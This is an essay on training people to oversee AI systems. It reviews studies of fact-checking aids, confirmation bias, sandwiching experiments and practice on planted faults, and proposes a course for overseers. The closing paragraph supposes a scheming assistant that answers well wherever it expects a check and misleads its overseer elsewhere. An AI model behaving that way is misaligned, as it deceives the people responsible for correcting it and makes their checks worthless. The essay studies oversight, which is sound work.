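Students in the hip X-ray experiments judged about 20 pictures a minute and found out at once whether they were right. Checking an AI system's writing takes much longer. When Jain and colleagues had online workers check single sentences from a chatbot's answers, using the web but no AI, each worker checked about 25 an hour. At that pace, the 1,121 examples that the best students needed to match radiologists would take 44 hours instead of 52 minutes.

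Faults in text also take more forms than broken bones do. An answer may misquote a source, contain a calculation error, leave out a condition that changes the advice, or address a slightly different question from the one asked. Since perceptual training mainly improves people's performance on the kind of material they practised, a course on spotting misquotations may do little to help them catch arithmetic errors. Answers usually come with reasons, too, and fluent reasons can make a wrong answer convincing.

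Reliable labels also take more work to produce. Surgeons had already confirmed the hip fractures while treating the patients, but to label 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues had three specially trained fact-checkers rate each one and took the majority view. A course for overseers can still use varied cases and immediate feedback, but it will have fewer examples, so trainees will have to learn more from each one.

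### When help makes checking worse

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested nine ways of showing this material to raters and compared them with giving raters no help, using about 72 different people for each. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that raters got right on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI's own verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

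| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than people working alone, even though the display warned them that it could be misleading. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not solve this problem. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own verdicts. They did better than people working alone when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

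Other researchers have found the same weakness in AI-written support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. They were much worse at spotting the wrong ones when a language model supplied the supporting information than when they had the source document. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right. The paper proposes measuring whether explanations help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which explanations in a training course should also do.

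### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Giving people time to investigate does not solve the problem either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

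GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, so after about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

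Some of that increase may have been reasonable. Suppose a search turns up no contradiction for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should then be

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 82%

confident. She will be more confident in many wrong answers too, without any bias, because her search was poor at exposing errors. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer in the cases it had got wrong. Whatever the mix of bias and weak searching, an overseer needs to learn what evidence would turn up if the answer were wrong, and to look for that.

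### What a sandwiching experiment measures

Researchers often test methods of scalable oversight with a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against experts' judgments or an answer key. The non-experts stand in for future overseers of systems that are more capable than any human.

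*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of this experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with four options, either from specialist exams or about a short story they had too little time to read. They could ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and a prediction explained below.

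| Task | People alone | Chatbot alone | Together | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57 | 57 | 75 | 76 |
| Questions about a story | 49 | 59 | 77 | 72 |

People using the chatbot did clearly better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested that people did better on the exam questions simply because they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

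A little arithmetic shows how far that strategy could go. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the chatbot is right about a share *m* of the rest, their accuracy will be

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

People who guess when they don't know an answer will be right a quarter of the time on those questions, so an unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the exam answers. If they took the chatbot's answer on the rest, and it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, which is almost exactly what people scored. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people know when they know and that the chatbot does equally well on the questions they find hard. But it shows that people could reach this score without any skill at catching the chatbot's mistakes.

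On the story questions, people scored five points higher than the formula predicts. Several asked the chatbot for quotations and then searched the story for them, so they may have been checking its answers as well as deferring to it. However, each average comes from only four people, so the gap is not strong evidence.

As evidence, Recchia and colleagues report that people exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway, so this alone doesn't show that the conversations were useless. The concern about deferring holds regardless, because a person who defers whenever she is unsure will never catch an error on a question she couldn't have answered herself. As questions get harder, *k* shrinks towards zero and the pair's reliability approaches the chatbot's.

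Sandwiching therefore measures aided accuracy, so even a large gain is a tool effect. Bowman and colleagues came close to measuring a trainer effect too. Their participants answered 100 questions with the chatbot, seeing the right answer after each, and then answered 100 different questions alone. But participants took no unaided test beforehand, and no group practised without the chatbot, so the later score has no baseline. The researchers expected little learning because the questions were so varied, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the aided work.

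The design would need only a few additions. Everyone would first take a test without help. Researchers would then randomly assign people to practise with or without the chatbot for the same length of time, and finally test everyone on new questions, again without help.

### The nearest evidence on training

A limited search found no controlled trial that trained people to rate AI answers and then tested them without help, though one may exist. The closest evidence is an incidental result in Jain and colleagues' study. Unaided raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round of experiments and 82.7% in the last, by which time many had practised on these and other fact-checking tasks. The gain is large, but there was no control group, and weaker raters may have stopped taking part.

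The improvement also changed which help was useful. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, practised raters scored 74.1% alone and 70.0% when they saw its evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Seeing quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that future assistants might aim to teach raters, but did not test this.

A short lesson can change how teenagers handle a chatbot's answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave classes of 13- to 15-year-olds in France a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, then checked the result. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, half of which left out information the chatbot needed. When pupils used one of these poor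 prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt was good, which suggests they were better at telling good answers from bad ones.

These pupils checked an AI's answers without advice from a second AI, on problems the workshop had not covered, and after a delay. But the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and the 40 pupils in the control group had no lesson. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop may also have taught pupils mainly to recognise a vague prompt, which is easier than finding an error in the answer to a well-written one.

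Feedback alone can help people tell AI-written text from human writing. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages and picked the one a person had written. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became significantly more accurate. Those who got their results only at the end made the most mistakes when they felt surest, a problem that immediate feedback largely removed. However, an overseer already knows that an AI wrote the answer and has to judge whether it is true, which the experiment did not test.

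In an older experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used a simple model to teach people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Guests had written half of the reviews, and people paid to invent a stay had written the other half. The model could separate the two kinds with 86% accuracy, mostly from word choice. The paid writers tended to write "Chicago" where real guests named a particular street or described the bathroom. The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or to none. In the tutorials with examples, people judged ten reviews, and after each one they saw the right answer and the words that had most influenced the model.

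Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. People who had taken a tutorial scored about 60%, slightly better than the group with no training, but the difference was significant for only two of the five tutorials. Carefully selected examples worked no better than random ones. In interviews, people said they had memorised words such as "Chicago" without understanding why they mattered. When the program highlighted informative words during the test as well, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ten examples are very few for perceptual training, and a list of suspicious words gives learners little help in reasoning about a new review.

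### Practice on faulty code

Code makes better training material than most text, because a program can check the labels. *BugSpotter* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to write faulty programs and runs tests to confirm that each one fails. Students then practise finding an input that makes the program go wrong.

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of practice into a role-play called HypoCompass. A language model plays several beginners who have written faulty programs, and the student plays their teaching assistant. She writes tests that might expose the fault, then picks an explanation for it from several options. The wrong explanations belong to other programs that fail in nearly the same way, so she can't rule them out at a glance. If she picks correctly, the model repairs the program and highlights the change.

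To vary the faults, HypoCompass also runs every faulty program on the same tests and records a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. Two programs that both have the record (1, 0, 1, 1) behave alike on these tests, even if their code looks different, while programs with the records (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) differ on three tests. The system picks the set of programs whose records differ most from one another.

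In a one-hour study, 19 students scored 11.7% higher after using HypoCompass than before, and finished the test 14% faster. People had written the bugs in both tests, so the students were not just recognising the model's style. But the study had no control group, and the students practised on a problem they had already met in the first test, so an hour with ordinary faulty programs might have helped as much.

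In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried planted faults on a much larger scale, with 917 students in a first programming course in Auckland. Students described a task in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system used the same model to write five slightly broken versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed a test. One typical fault made a counter go up by two instead of one, and another started a loop one place beyond the end of a list. If the original code failed those tests, the student saw it unchanged.

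Students repaired planted faults much more easily than natural ones. When they edited the first code they saw, they fixed it without further help from the model in 92% of cases with a planted fault and 63% of cases with a natural one. The typical repair changed four characters for a planted fault and 24 for a natural one. This is expected because the system planted faults only in otherwise correct code, while natural faults often came from misunderstanding the whole task. A reviewer who trained only on planted faults might become very good at finding wrong symbols but still approve a tidy program that does the wrong thing.

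The Auckland students also knew when their code had failed a test, so they practised finding and repairing a known fault, whereas a reviewer must first decide whether there is one. The researchers had no control group and did not test whether students later became better at reviewing, so their results show how people respond to planted faults but not how much they learn from them.

### A course built on planted faults

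A course for overseers could combine the parts of these studies that worked. It would start with answers an AI system gave during ordinary work, and people would first have to work out which were correct. Suppose 10% of the answers contain a fault and a checker misses 30% of those. About 3% of the answers she passes will be faulty. If a second checker with the same miss rate independently reviews them, that share will fall to about 1%, or by less if both checkers tend to miss the same faults.

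Someone then plants one fault in a sound answer and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a company might ask an AI system whether its spam filter flagged a larger share of messages in June than in May. The filter flagged 60 of 1,000 messages in May and 90 of 2,000 in June.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Sound | No. The share fell from 6% to 4.5%, although the number of flagged messages rose. |
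| Faulty | Yes. The filter flagged 90 messages in June, up from 60 in May, an increase of 50%. |

The numbers in the faulty version are all correct, but it compares numbers of messages when the question was about shares. A checker who doesn't know which version is which then has to confirm both labels, here by dividing 60 by 1,000 and 90 by 2,000. This step catches planted faults that turn out to be harmless and edits that introduce a second mistake. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a study that planted errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers used only cases on which experts clearly agreed, and made each false score differ from the original by at least two points.

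The trainee sees one version, chosen at random. Before getting any feedback, she decides whether to accept the answer, says how sure she is, and marks the sentence she thinks is wrong. Recording her confidence shows her which mistakes she makes when she feels certain. She then sees both versions, called a counterfactual pair, side by side with the difference marked. A short note explains that the faulty version was tempting because the number of flagged messages did go up.

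One pair could wrongly teach her that answers about numbers of messages are always faulty, so the course also needs a case where the same wording is acceptable. If the filter had checked only 1,000 messages in June, the share would have risen from 6% to 9%, and "Yes" would be right. Other cases would use other faults, such as a quotation that doesn't support the claim, a missing exception, or a cause inferred from a coincidence. Some should come from natural errors, since planted ones tend to be too neat. An AI can easily write many of the variations, but someone else should choose the final set, because even correctly labelled examples can mislead if the selection is skewed.

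Training sessions should probably be short. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging AI-written news became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 items and less accurate after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. These numbers are only a rough guide because the paper's figures conflict. It reports at least five judgments per person, but also 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, an average of about 2.2 each.

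The final test would take place some weeks later, without AI help, on new answers. Some would contain natural faults that independent checkers had found, but a realistic share would be sound, since faults are rare at work. A control group would spend as long judging ordinary AI answers, with the same kind of feedback. If the trained group had a higher d′ than the control group, it would have learned something from the planted faults that ordinary practice did not teach. Scoring each type of fault separately would show whether the gain was limited to the types in the course.

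### When the system knows more than the overseer

The main objection to such a course is that human skill improves slowly and has limits, while AI systems keep getting better. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study struggled with questions that a lawyer or surgeon could answer, and a course of a few hours could not have given them that expertise. If a system produces a research plan that even the best specialists can't follow, practice at spotting misquotations won't enable anyone to judge it.

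An overseer who can't judge the plan as a whole can often still answer a narrower question about it. For example, she may not know whether a treatment is right for a patient, but she can check whether the trial cited in its favour included anyone of that patient's age. Jain and colleagues' best form of help worked somewhat like this, since raters only had to decide whether some quotations supported one sentence. Training could make people faster and more accurate at such checks, which would stay useful as the answers became more advanced.

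An answer can pass every narrow check and still be wrong, because it omits an important fact or because its parts don't together support its conclusion. Somebody also has to choose the questions, and GPT-4's suggestions show that an AI may choose poorly. Overseers would need practice at noticing missing questions, which is harder to teach with planted faults than spotting wrong numbers.

The labels used to train reviewers can come from automated checks instead of a person's unaided judgement. For example, a set of tests can show that a program fails even if no reviewer could have seen the fault by reading it. A reviewer could study many such failures and learn to recognise what they have in common, much as grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. This training would be useful even though a machine can already check for the faults, because some tests are too slow or expensive to run on every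 change, and the reviewer may recognise a similar fault in a case that no test covers. The method works only for properties that a machine can check, and tests of a program's output can't show whether it was a good idea to write the program.

Overseers can also learn to judge the AI that helps them, even if they have less knowledge than it does. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study came to trust their chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

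Deliberately teaching people how an AI system fails has had mixed results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's failure patterns, which did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model. The paper reports a benefit on a different measure and suggests that the approach could still reduce over-reliance. Even good lessons would need updating whenever the model changed.

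Overseers most need to judge an AI assistant's reliability on questions whose answers no one can establish, which is also where judging it is hardest. An overseer can learn how reliable the assistant is only on questions that someone can check, and must then assume that it is about as reliable on the rest. An honest assistant may be worse at harder questions, in which case its record will make her trust it too much. A scheming assistant could answer well wherever it expected a check and mislead her elsewhere, and she would not discover this however much she practised on checkable questions.
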